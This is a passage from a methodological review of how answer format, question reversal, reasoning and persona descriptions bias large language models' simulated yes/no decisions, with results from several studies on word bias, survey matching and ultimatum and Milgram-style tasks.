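The second part shows whether the model favours the first or the last option. The third shows whether it favours an affirmative answer even when it does not have to write "yes", a tendency Huang calls verdict attachment.

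Two numbers summarise each pair of reversed questions. Let p₊ be the share of answers that choose the cost–benefit course when choosing it takes a "yes", and p₋ the share when choosing it takes a "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, measures the model's stance, from −1 (always against the cost–benefit course) to 1 (always for it). The second, b, measures the model's bias towards one answer word and is positive when that word is "yes".

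Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve?" 80% of the time and "yes" to "oppose?" 70% of the time. It therefore says "no" to "oppose?" 30% of the time, so p₊ = 0.80 and p₋ = 0.30, which gives z = 0.10 and b = 0.50. The model is close to neutral about the dilemma but strongly biased toward "yes". Asking only "approve?" would give an estimate of 80% support, while asking only "oppose?" would give 30%. The average is 55%, and each single-question estimate differs from it by half of b, or 25 points.

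However, averaging the two questions reveals little about a model's opinion when the model is strongly biased toward one answer. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the absolute values of z and b add up to at most 1. A model with b = −0.9 therefore has a z between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever it would have answered in another format. Its average support will be close to 50% because it answers "no" to nearly everything, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a balanced opinion.

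### Opposite patterns in two models

With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias of all 23 configurations. When the prompt listed "yes" first, b was −0.91. The estimates imply that it was −0.48 when "no" came first. Half the sum of these two numbers gives the pull of the word, and half the difference gives the pull of the position:

word = (−0.91 − 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.21

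Sonnet 4.5 thus favored the word "no" and, more weakly, whichever option came last. These two biases add up when the options are ordered "yes or no" and partly cancel when they are ordered "no or yes". When letters replaced the words, the model showed no clear preference for affirmative answers (+0.04), but it favored the letter B.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on the simple reversal. The contrast between "approve?" and "oppose?" was −0.08, and its 95% interval included zero. But with letters, the model had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, the largest in the study. The table converts the estimates into shares of "yes", averaged over dilemmas and the order of the options.

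| Model and answer format | "Yes" to "approve?" | "Yes" to "oppose?" | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, "yes" and "no" | 8% | 22% | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, "yes" and "no" | 41% | 56% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, "A" and "B" | 57% | 85% | +0.42 |

Huang describes Luna's verdict attachment, its pull towards affirmative answers, as a hidden bias that a simple reversal misses. The pull also appeared when numbers, plus and minus signs, or other words served as labels, at all three reasoning settings. But Luna's total bias is near zero when it answers in plain "yes" or "no", so something would have to cancel the pull there, such as an equally strong pull towards the word "no". The Chinese words for "yes" and "no" offer a partial check. When they served as labels, Luna showed almost no attraction to either word (+0.02) but still a pull of +0.36 towards the affirmative answer. This fits better with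 a bias that arises when a label has to stand for "yes" than with two hidden biases that cancel. Switching from plain "yes" and "no" to letters to avoid word bias may therefore introduce a bias that the plain answers didn't have.

The result also depends on how the researcher reverses the question, and a model that passes one kind of reversal can fail another. Huang repeated the experiment on three models, replacing "approve?" and "oppose?" with two complete questions, one for each course of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from between 0.38 and 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13 in the three label sets that Huang compared, and all the new intervals included zero. Luna also showed a pull of 0.29 towards the word "no", which was absent in the first version. The pull towards "no" grew stronger for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

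Sonnet 4.5's figures need some caution because the script could not parse about 19% of its replies to the yes/no questions. For "oppose?" with "no" listed first, the share was 44%. Only 43% of the planned sets of matched answers were complete. Missing answers alone are unlikely to explain a bias this large, but they could explain the exact split between word and position.

Sonnet 4.5 also showed signs of omission bias. Huang asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Five of the situations have an "action" and an "omission" version, which presumably differ in whether the cost–benefit course requires doing something. In four of the five, Sonnet 4.5 rated that course more favourably in the omission version. The average difference across the five was 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, and most of it came from a single situation. Omission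 bias may therefore affect the model's stance, but the pull towards "no" is a separate, additional effect.

### No general lean towards "no"

All 23 configurations had at least one component whose interval excluded zero, though with so many comparisons some would do so by chance. By Huang's stricter count, which corrects for this and ignores effects below 0.05, 20 of the 23 still show a bias. The intervals are based on at most 18 dilemmas, and the large number of requests does not make up for having so few. In simulations based on the same data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

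The direction of the bias varied by model. With reasoning off, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 leaned towards "no", while the later Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes" (+0.11). GPT-5.5 showed no clear lean with reasoning off and leaned slightly towards "no" with reasoning on. The larger position effects in the Claude models favoured the last option, while both Gemini models favoured the first. Neither model size nor release date predicted the pattern.

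Braun's finding of a general lean towards "no" conflicts less with these mixed results than it seems to. In the recount above, the lean is not uniform, and four older models lean towards "yes". The studies also use different materials, since a contract clause has a correct classification and a moral dilemma is a matter of judgment. No model appears in both studies, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the models and how much from the questions. A researcher therefore has to measure the lean for the model, question and format in use, and cannot apply a standard correction.

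Such a measurement can also go out of date. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers in June and August 2026 under the same model name. A measure of its order effect roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while the contrast between "approve?" and "oppose?" stayed at −0.273. The change in the order effect is based on only 11 matched groups of prompts, but it suggests that researchers should record the dates of their runs and repeat some of the prompts later.

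### Larger effects in close dilemmas

The acceptability ratings give an estimate of each model's stance without yes/no answers. Huang rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the average rating of the rule-following course from that of the cost–benefit course. The result, θ, runs from −1 to 1. Ratings of the same dilemma with different wordings and scales agreed fairly well, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21.

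Plotting b against θ shows that the pull of the word is largest where the model is nearly indifferent and disappears where its stance is firm. That is the pattern one would expect from the arithmetic of close decisions. Huang describes it with a logistic curve:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

Here m measures how far the answer format shifts the decision, and s measures how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as its stance changes. For the word effect in Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, the estimates were m = −0.11 and s = 0.20. When the model is exactly undecided (θ = 0), the curve gives 36% support for the cost–benefit course if supporting it takes a "yes" and 64% if it takes a "no", a gap of 27 points before rounding. When the model clearly favours that course (θ = 0.6), support is 92% and 97%, and the gap falls to 5 points.

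A small average bias can therefore mean that a model is stable or only that the questions were easy for it, since almost any model looks stable on easy questions. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near indifference on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias toward the word "yes" or "no", which is fairly good evidence that the words have little effect on its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was near indifference on only three, so its low average is little evidence of how it would behave on closer questions.

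Tjuatja and colleagues earlier found no consistent link between a model's uncertainty and how much a rewording changed its answers, which seems to contradict this pattern. But they measured uncertainty by the spread of the model's answers to the original question. By that measure, Sonnet 4.5 would look very certain because it answers "no" almost every time, even though it also answers "no" to the opposite question. The ratings avoid this problem because they don't depend on the format being tested.

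Huang also used the fitted curve to predict results for ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes/no answers. The test covered only Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. The predicted average effect of the word was −0.44, and the observed effect was −0.49. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20. For the position effect (predicted −0.37, observed −0.32), reusing the old average would have come closer. The curve reasonably predicts the average bias across a set of questions, but it cannot be used to correct the answer to a single question.

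### The limited help from reasoning

Letting a model reason before answering reduced the largest biases. With "yes" listed first, Sonnet 4.5's contrast between the reversed questions shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. At its maximum setting, Opus 5 had almost no bias of any kind on the yes/no questions.

Other models improved only partly or got worse. Maximum reasoning nearly removed Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option but left its pull towards "no" in place. GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable word bias without reasoning, but it had a pull towards "yes" of 0.18 at the low setting and 0.10 at the high setting. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull towards affirmative answers in the letter format fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22 as reasoning increased, but the simple contrast hardly moved, so looking at it alone would have suggested that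 reasoning made no difference.

Asking a model to reason also does not guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of requests, and Sonnet 4.6 used none on 96.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. A study that reports results "with reasoning" should therefore also report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

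### Decisions in free text

In the last part of the study, the model read the dilemma and wrote in its own words what it would do, with no "yes", "no" or letters to choose from. A second model then recorded which course of action the first had chosen, or that it had chosen neither. The test covered 21 of the 23 configurations and produced 23,035 replies.

The models rarely used this freedom to avoid a decision. Two judge models from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and whenever they disagreed, one had found a decision and the other had not. Huang also checked 120 deliberately difficult replies by hand, and nearly all the disagreements there were also about whether the reply contained a decision.

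For each model, Huang correlated the free-text decisions across the dilemmas with the ratings and with z, the stance from the reversed yes/no questions. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases, so a typical model orders the dilemmas in much the same way under all three methods. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the weakest correlation with z, at 0.70. This makes sense because its strong tendency to answer "no" limits how much z can vary.

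The correlations do not show that the shares agree, because a model could support the cost–benefit course 20 percentage points more often in free text than in yes/no answers and still rank the dilemmas in the same order.

### From the model's own answers to simulated people

In Braun's results and Huang's main ones, the models answered without a persona. Huang's full set of prompts includes 12 persona wordings, but the paper gives no separate results for them. Any conclusion from these studies about simulated respondents is therefore an inference.

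Part of that inference is fairly safe, because a prompt about Denise that ends in "Answer only yes or no" also ties each verdict to a word and a position, and nothing about a name or a job would obviously change that. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on how close the decision is for that persona. The persona might also change the model's bias toward one answer, for example if the model treats some kinds of people as more agreeable than others.

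Extra text can change some models' answers. Huang ran Gemini 3 Flash both directly and through a client program that added unrelated instructions. On the scale from −1 to 1, the model's stance on a dilemma differed by an average of 0.34 between the two runs, although they were also done at different times. A similar comparison for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a difference of only 0.055.

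If the logistic curve holds for personas, the bias would distort the size of differences between groups as well as overall shares. For example, the estimates for Sonnet 4.6 imply that a group of simulated people clearly in favour (θ = 0.6) and an undecided group (θ = 0) would differ by 56 points when "yes" means support (92% against 36%), but by 34 points when "no" means support (97% against 64%). Both wordings would still show correctly which group is more in favour.

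A researcher can check for this by asking every persona both versions of the question, in both answer orders, and calculating b for each group. This takes four times as many requests. Even if b is the same in every group, the comparison could still be misleading, because a bias of the same strength affects close decisions most. But the check does show how much the reported difference between the groups changes when the question is reversed.

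## Experiments on the form of the answer: one word, reasoning, percentages or free text

Asking a question in both directions shows how strongly the words "yes" and "no" affect an answer, but it doesn't test the answer format, which can also change the decision. A model simulating Denise might turn down a job offer when limited to one word, but accept it in a full sentence or put her chance of accepting at 55%.

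The table shows the five main formats, each with an invented example of output. The braces are part of JSON, a notation that programs can read easily.

| Format | Sample output | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | "I" 63%, "No" 20%, "Yes" 12%, other words 5% | No, or a 38% chance of yes (12 out of 32) |
| Restricted choice | {"answer_option": "no"} | No |
| Reasoning, then choice | {"reasoning": "The raise is small and the drive is long.", "answer_option": "no"} | No |
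| Stated percentages | {"yes": 35, "no": 65} | A 35% chance of yes |
| Free text, classified afterwards | "I'd thank them for the offer, but I'm staying at the school." | No, after a second step that classifies the text |

### Instruction, block and lack of reasoning

"One-word answer" can refer to three separate features of an experiment. The first is an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer only yes or no". This instruction changes the scores the model computes for each word, but the model may still write something else.

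Software can restrict a model's answers to "yes" or "no" outside the prompt, for example by adding a large number to the logits of those two words. Kreutner and colleagues' software offers this restriction as an optional addition to the instruction in the prompt.

Whether a model reasons before answering is independent of both the answer's length and any restriction on its wording. A reasoning model can write a thousand words of thinking before a one-word answer, and a researcher can let a model reason freely in one field of a form and allow only "yes" or "no" in the next.

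Blocking every word except "yes" and "no" can change which answer the model gives more often. Suppose the model would begin its reply to Denise's prompt with "I" 90% of the time, "Yes" 6% and "No" 4%. If nine out of ten replies that begin with "I" turn the job down and the rest accept it, the model accepts in 15% of its written replies (6% plus a tenth of 90%). With the other words blocked, it accepts in 60% (6% out of the 10% for "Yes" and "No" together).

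### When the first word differs from the written answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first token and its written answer disagree. They asked six models of the Llama 2 and Mistral generation 414 opinion questions from US surveys, with the lettered options in ten different orders. The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written reply in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Stricter instructions, such as "only give a single letter", reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

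Refusals caused much of the mismatch between the first-token probabilities and the written answers. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer about half of the questions, but ranking the first-token probabilities always produces an option. Other replies began with a word like "Sure", so their first token didn't give the answer.

When the prompt included an example that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers did not favor C as heavily. In a yes/no survey, an example that ends in "Answer: no" may similarly bias the first token toward "no".

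*Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were also more stable when the prompt changed, except in a model whose first token usually matched its written answer. These models are old, so their mismatch rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a mismatch can arise in any model that starts its reply with something other than the answer, as GPT-4o did in the diaper experiment.

### Forced choices and free text

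An alternative is to let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. In an early test, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that this can reverse the result. They used the Political Compass Test, which asks how far a person agrees with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". When the prompt listed the four options without demanding a choice, four of the ten models never picked one. Most earlier studies had therefore added a demand to choose. In one version of this demand, Röttger and colleagues also told the model that the user would lose their job if it did not choose.

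They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance on each statement in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues prefer free text because it is closer to how people use chatbots. But the one-sided shift does not show which format is better, because the forced format could push the model towards agreement or the essays could push it towards disagreement. In a simulation of Denise, the better format is the one whose answers are closer to what people like her decide.

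Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four newer models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where the narrator asks who is at fault. The standard prompt asked for one of five verdicts. When the researchers sent only the story and had another model classify the reply, 55% of the verdicts changed, whereas three runs of the standard prompt disagreed in only 8.3% of cases. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and 21% of the free-text replies contained no verdict.

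Part of this change occurs because the task is different. When the models were given a story without an instruction, they were not asked for a verdict, and they mostly responded with support and advice. Huang's free-text prompt described both courses of action and asked for a decision, and nearly every reply gave one. A free-text question to Denise should therefore end with a clear request to decide.

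The 55% is also higher than it would be for typical posts, because the researchers drew equal numbers of stories from four verdict categories. Verdicts that blame only the other person are the most stable, and they make up more than half of the full collection but only a quarter of this sample.

Free-text replies also have to be classified reliably. Two people classified 100 of the replies, a sample that included extra ambiguous cases. They agreed on 66% when they had five categories and on 89% when they only had to say whether the narrator was at fault. Automatic classifiers vary widely in accuracy. In the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, simple text matching identified the right option in 55% of replies, while a small model trained on hand-labelled replies did so in 99%. If a classifier swaps yes and no in 5% of replies, a 20-point difference between two groups shrinks to 18 points.

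### Eight methods scored against four surveys

None of these comparisons used personas or checked the answers against those of real people, but *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) did both. The study generated 32 million simulated answers using eight methods, four political surveys and eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models come from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and have 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of them ran both with and without reasoning, making ten model setups in all.

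Each persona described a real respondent to one of four surveys. Three surveys recorded vote choices. One covered the 2016 US presidential election, with three options (Clinton, Trump or not voting), and the other two covered the German elections of 2017 and 2025, with nine and ten options respectively. The fourth recorded 500 Americans' answers to seven questions about social and cultural change, on five-point scales. The prompt began "You are a political scientist predicting responses", so the task was closer to predicting a person's answer than to answering as that person.

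The eight methods are variants of the five formats. Three read token probabilities, either without blocking any words, with all words except the answer options blocked, or after the fixed opening "My answer is". Another three use restricted choice, restricted choice after reasoning, and stated percentages. In the last two, the model writes free text and then classifies its own text, either as one option or as a percentage for each option.

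For each survey, a regression estimated how much a method improved the match with individual respondents over plain first-token probabilities. The macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures this match. A method scores higher when its predictions of an option are more often right and when it identifies more of the people who chose that option. Small parties count as much as large ones in the score.

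The last column of the table shows Fleiss's kappa for the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. It measures how much the answers agree when the options appear in reverse order or with letters instead of full text. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Kappa |
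|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |
| First token, other words blocked | +0.082 | +0.051 | +0.066* | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | +0.013* | +0.069 | +0.059* | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015* | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then restricted choice | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
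| Stated percentages | +0.118 | +0.233 | +0.216 | +0.011* | 0.60 |
| Free text, then one option | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then percentages | +0.114 | +0.212 | +0.177 | +0.018 | 0.69 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Restricted choice did best on all three vote questions. In plain accuracy, it beat first-token probabilities by 10 percentage points for the US election, 30 for the 2017 German election and 12 for the 2025 German election. On the attitude questions, it was 0.6 points more accurate, which was not significant. In the larger models, its answers were also much more stable than those from first-token probabilities (a kappa of 0.74 against 0.27). In models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, however, first-token probabilities gave more stable answers (0.34 against 0.18).

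Some of the gain in accuracy comes from having fewer invalid answers, which were counted as wrong. The token-probability methods produced more of them, especially with reasoning models. For the 2017 German election, the regression estimate of accuracy for first-token probabilities with Llama 8B is 8.8%, below the 11% expected from random guessing among nine options.

In the table, adding a block to the first-token method roughly doubled kappa, from 0.27 to 0.53. But F1 rose only about half as much as under restricted choice for the US vote, and between a fifth and a third as much for the German votes. Both methods use an instruction and a block, so something else must explain the rest of the gain. Under restricted choice, the model writes the chosen option into a short JSON form. Ahnert and colleagues suggest this is closer to the test-like tasks on which developers train chat models, but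 the experiment did not isolate that cause.

Free text followed by classification was about as stable as restricted choice and only slightly worse on the votes, but it took far more computing time. Ahnert and colleagues therefore recommend trying the restricted methods first.

Every question had between three and ten options, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain for yes/no decisions. It might be smaller, because a first-token method needs a token that clearly identifies each option, and "yes" and "no" meet that condition more easily than the names of ten parties.

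### Stated percentages and group shares

Restricted choice gives each persona a single answer, which can distort the shares in a group. Ahnert and colleagues measured this distortion for the vote questions with the total variation distance. This is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. With two options, it is the difference between the model's share of "yes" and the human share. If 70 of 100 people like Denise accept the job and the model answers "yes" for all 100, the distance is 0.30. If the model states a 65% chance for each, the distance is 0.05.

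Compared with first-token probabilities, stated percentages reduced the distance by 0.219 for the 2017 German vote, and restricted choice reduced it by 0.165. For the US vote, stated percentages reduced it by 0.028 and restricted choice increased it by 0.045, but neither change was significant. Stated percentages also did best on the attitude questions, for which the researchers used a different distance measure.

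Stated percentages gave the best group distributions on average across the surveys. For the German vote of 2025, however, they reduced the distance by 0.296, slightly less than the free-text methods and restricted choice with reasoning (0.306 to 0.319).

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a similar advantage in a simpler test where models simulated a biased coin. The models' token probabilities were far from the coin's bias. The models came much closer when they stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in a row. The researchers call this a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", meaning that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to produce it when it samples.

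*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities usually concentrate on a few answers, more than human opinions do. It also notes that a short written sequence gives an imprecise estimate. Even if the 30 answers were independent, the standard error at a 50/50 split would be 9 percentage points.

An epidemic model like Dewberry Hollow needs a yes or no from each agent every day, but it can still use stated percentages. If the language model gives an agent a 35% chance of staying at home, the program can draw a random number to keep the agent at home with that probability.

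The main weakness of a stated percentage is that it can be ambiguous. For Denise, 35% could mean the share of similar people who would accept the job or how strongly she herself leans towards it. The prompt should make clear which is meant. The percentages can also shift when the prompt changes. In the larger models Ahnert and colleagues tested, the option with the highest stated percentage changed more often across layouts than the answer under restricted choice (kappa of 0.60 against 0.74).

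### What reasoning changes in a simulated choice

Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent gain from letting a simulated person reason before answering. Restricted choice with reasoning scored slightly below restricted choice alone on the three vote questions and above it on the attitude questions. The two Qwen models that ran in both modes also did worse on the German votes and better on the attitude questions with reasoning on. Their averages include the token-probability methods, which produced more unreadable answers from reasoning models, so reasoning itself may not explain all of the drop on the German votes.

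Because a model computes each word from the text before it, an explanation can influence a decision only if it comes first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested both orders. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one (20.5% of verdicts, up from 15.2%). The format of the prompt also affected models built for long reasoning, changing 19.4% of their verdicts.

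Even an explanation written before the answer may have little to do with the decision. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. The small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of tasks, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. On multiple-choice questions, 59% of its answers stayed the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end, compared with 19% on numerical problems.

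Datta and colleagues used factual and technical tasks, so the percentages may not apply to a persona's decision. But they are a reason not to assume that the written explanation caused the answer. If Denise's reply gives the long drive as the reason, a researcher can check by removing the forty minutes from the prompt and asking again.

Reasoning helps when a question has a correct answer to work out. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, limited how long seven models could reason about exam questions and forced them to answer if they had not finished. Average accuracy rose from 53% with no reasoning to 66% with up to 500 tokens and 77% with up to 16,000.

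The study also gave the same partial reasoning to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one that writes an answer and one that only scores a fixed list of options. Their average accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. On these questions, the amount of reasoning affected accuracy far more than whether the model wrote its answer or scored the options.

A personal decision usually has no correct answer, but a reasoning model may treat it as a calculation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models without personas and 360 people in the US make choices between two gambles. They compared these choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with the agent's choices was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for the people.

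Suppose a person can choose between $60 for certain and a 70% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $70 on average, so an imaginary agent that maximizes expected value takes it every time, while many people might prefer the certain $60. A population simulated with a reasoning model could give very stable answers and still be wrong about everyone who prefers the $60.

The reasoning models were also largely unaffected by the order of the gambles and by whether the prompt presented them as gains or losses. The conversational models reacted strongly to both. In most comparisons, the conversational models were slightly closer to people than the reasoning models were, but still not close. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues think this selection exaggerated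 how far people depart from choosing the higher expected payoff.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most of the conversational models towards the option with the higher expected payoff, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The study did not test whether it mattered that the explanation came before or after the choice.

Denise's prompt also contains numbers (a 10% raise and forty minutes of driving), so reasoning could turn her decision into a calculation that few people would make. In Huang's experiment, reasoning reduced the largest word and position biases. Together with the results on gambles, this suggests that reasoning can make a model's answers more coherent without making them more like a person's.

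### Good results for restricted choice, bad results for yes/no

Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricting a model to the permitted answers, while Huang found that "yes" and "no" can distort the answer. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ahnert and colleagues compared models' choices among named options, such as "Clinton" and "Trump", with real people's votes. Huang tested whether models without a persona answered a yes/no question and its reverse coherently, and did not compare their answers with human ones.

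A model can pass either test, accuracy or consistency, and fail the other. Suppose 70% of a group would accept a job offer in real life. A model that says "yes" to "Do you accept?" for 72% of the personas looks accurate. But if it also says "yes" to "Do you turn the offer down?" for 60% of them, the second question implies that only 40% accept. Comparing the model with human answers to the first question would not reveal this contradiction. Another model might put acceptance at 40% under both wordings, which is consistent but 30 points too low.

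The kappa of 0.74 does not rule out such a contradiction, because Ahnert and colleagues changed the order of the options and replaced their names with letters but did not reverse the question. If a model is biased towards the word "Trump", its answers look the same as predictions that the person votes for Trump, and reversing the order of the options may not reveal the bias. Reversing a yes/no question would reveal this kind of bias.

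To avoid "yes" and "no", a prompt can name both courses of action, such as "take the new job" and "stay at the school", and restrict the model to those. The model could still favor the first or last option. None of the studies here tests whether naming the actions makes a persona's decisions more reliable.

None of them combines the two tests either. An experiment that did so would ask real people a yes/no question, with a random half getting the reversed form, and build a persona for each person. For each persona, the model would answer both forms in both option orders and all five formats, which takes at most 20 prompts. With 1,000 people and ten runs of each prompt, the model would give at most 200,000 answers, less than 1% of the number that Ahnert and colleagues generated. Further runs could switch the block and the reasoning on and off separately. The results would show whether the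 format that best matches human answers also gives consistent answers when the question is reversed, and how much human answers shift between the two forms.

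## Experiments on persona descriptions and personality traits

Denise's prompt describes her as careful with money and averse to sudden change, which nearly answers the question about the job offer. A model that turns the job down may simply be following those words. A persona trait should affect the same decisions that it affects in real people, in the same direction, and no others. Two descriptions of the same Denise should also lead to the same answer.

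### The Big Five and the ways to write a persona

Researchers usually describe personality with the Big Five traits, which the epidemic model also used. Many researchers call intellect "openness to experience" and measure neuroticism instead of its opposite, emotional stability. Psychologists measure where a person falls on each trait's scale with questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory, in which people rate 44 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Agreeing with some of the statements lowers the trait's score, which offsets the tendency to agree with everything.

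A personality score summarises how a person tends to behave across many situations. Researchers can put this information into a prompt in several ways, and many studies combine them.

| Format | Invented example for Denise |
|---|---|
| Trait adjectives | "You are very organized, very careful and a bit shy." |
| Questionnaire scores | "Conscientiousness: 4.3 out of 5. Extraversion: 2.4 out of 5." |
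| Demographic facts | "You are a 46-year-old woman and work as a school secretary." |
| Life story | "When you were nine, your father lost his job and the family moved twice in a year." |
| Past answers | "Would you move house for a better job? Your answer: No." |

### Ultimatum offers with and without traits

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

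In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) had three models play the game with 100 coins. The models' personas came from a survey of 1,000 people in the United States that measured 21 behavioural traits, including altruism, patience, risk aversion and dislike of having less than others. One version of the personas used all 21 traits, and another used six, one for each main dimension in the data. In each version, a model acted as 1,000 responders at temperature 0 and received the same 1,000 offers, taken from an earlier experiment with people.

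Without a persona, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With personality traits, they rejected more of the low offers, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human responders, in hundredths. This measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other, so a lower value means a closer match.

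| Model | No traits | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

The better version of the persona cut the distance by 69% for GPT-4o, 58% for Claude and 64% for Gemini. The gains were smaller for proposers, at 14% to 33%. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that proposers are harder to steer with fixed traits because they have to anticipate the other player's reaction.

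These are large improvements on a binary decision, but some of the gain may come from variety alone. At temperature 0 and without personas, the 1,000 responders are identical, so all those who see the same offer should give the same answer. Almost any set of differing personas would make the acceptance curve more gradual. A control group with randomly drawn trait values would show how much the real values add. The traits and the human decisions also came from different groups of people, so the study cannot show whether a simulated person decides as the real person with those traits would.

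### Traits that push decisions the wrong way

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, tested whether single traits move decisions in the human direction. They described each trait at nine levels by adding words such as "a bit", "very" or "extremely" to a list of adjectives. Seven models then accepted or rejected offers from a $10 ultimatum game, 50 times for each combination of offer and trait level. To separate the effect of the trait from that of the money, the researchers fitted

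acceptance = θ(level) + θ(offer) × offer + constant

Acceptance is 1 or 0, and θ(level) is a separate number for each of the nine trait levels. If a trait makes people more willing to accept, θ(level) should rise from level 1 to level 9.

Mehta (2007) found that more agreeable people and more open people were more likely to accept unfair offers. The models matched this for agreeableness, but in all seven, the more "open" personas rejected more offers. Four rewordings of the prompt for GPT-4o-mini did not change the openness result. In every model except GPT-4, a stronger adjective sometimes moved acceptance against the overall trend.

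The second test was a text version of the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The model continued the story and was then asked whether the teacher had stopped or disobeyed. In experiments with people, Bègue and colleagues (2015) found that agreeable and conscientious participants gave stronger shocks. The table shows the average shock level at which the simulated teachers left the experiment.

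| Model | Least agreeable | No personality | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

All three models reversed the human pattern. With GPT-4o, every highly agreeable teacher quit before the level at which the learner stops responding. The gap was almost the same with a different introduction to the story.

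"Agreeable" can mean going along with the experimenter or being kind to the learner. Zakazov and colleagues observed that the trait worked as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was, and that agreeable teachers often apologized to the learner. The people in the 2015 experiment may have been agreeable mainly towards the experimenter. A researcher who writes "agreeable" in a prompt does not control which meaning the model applies.

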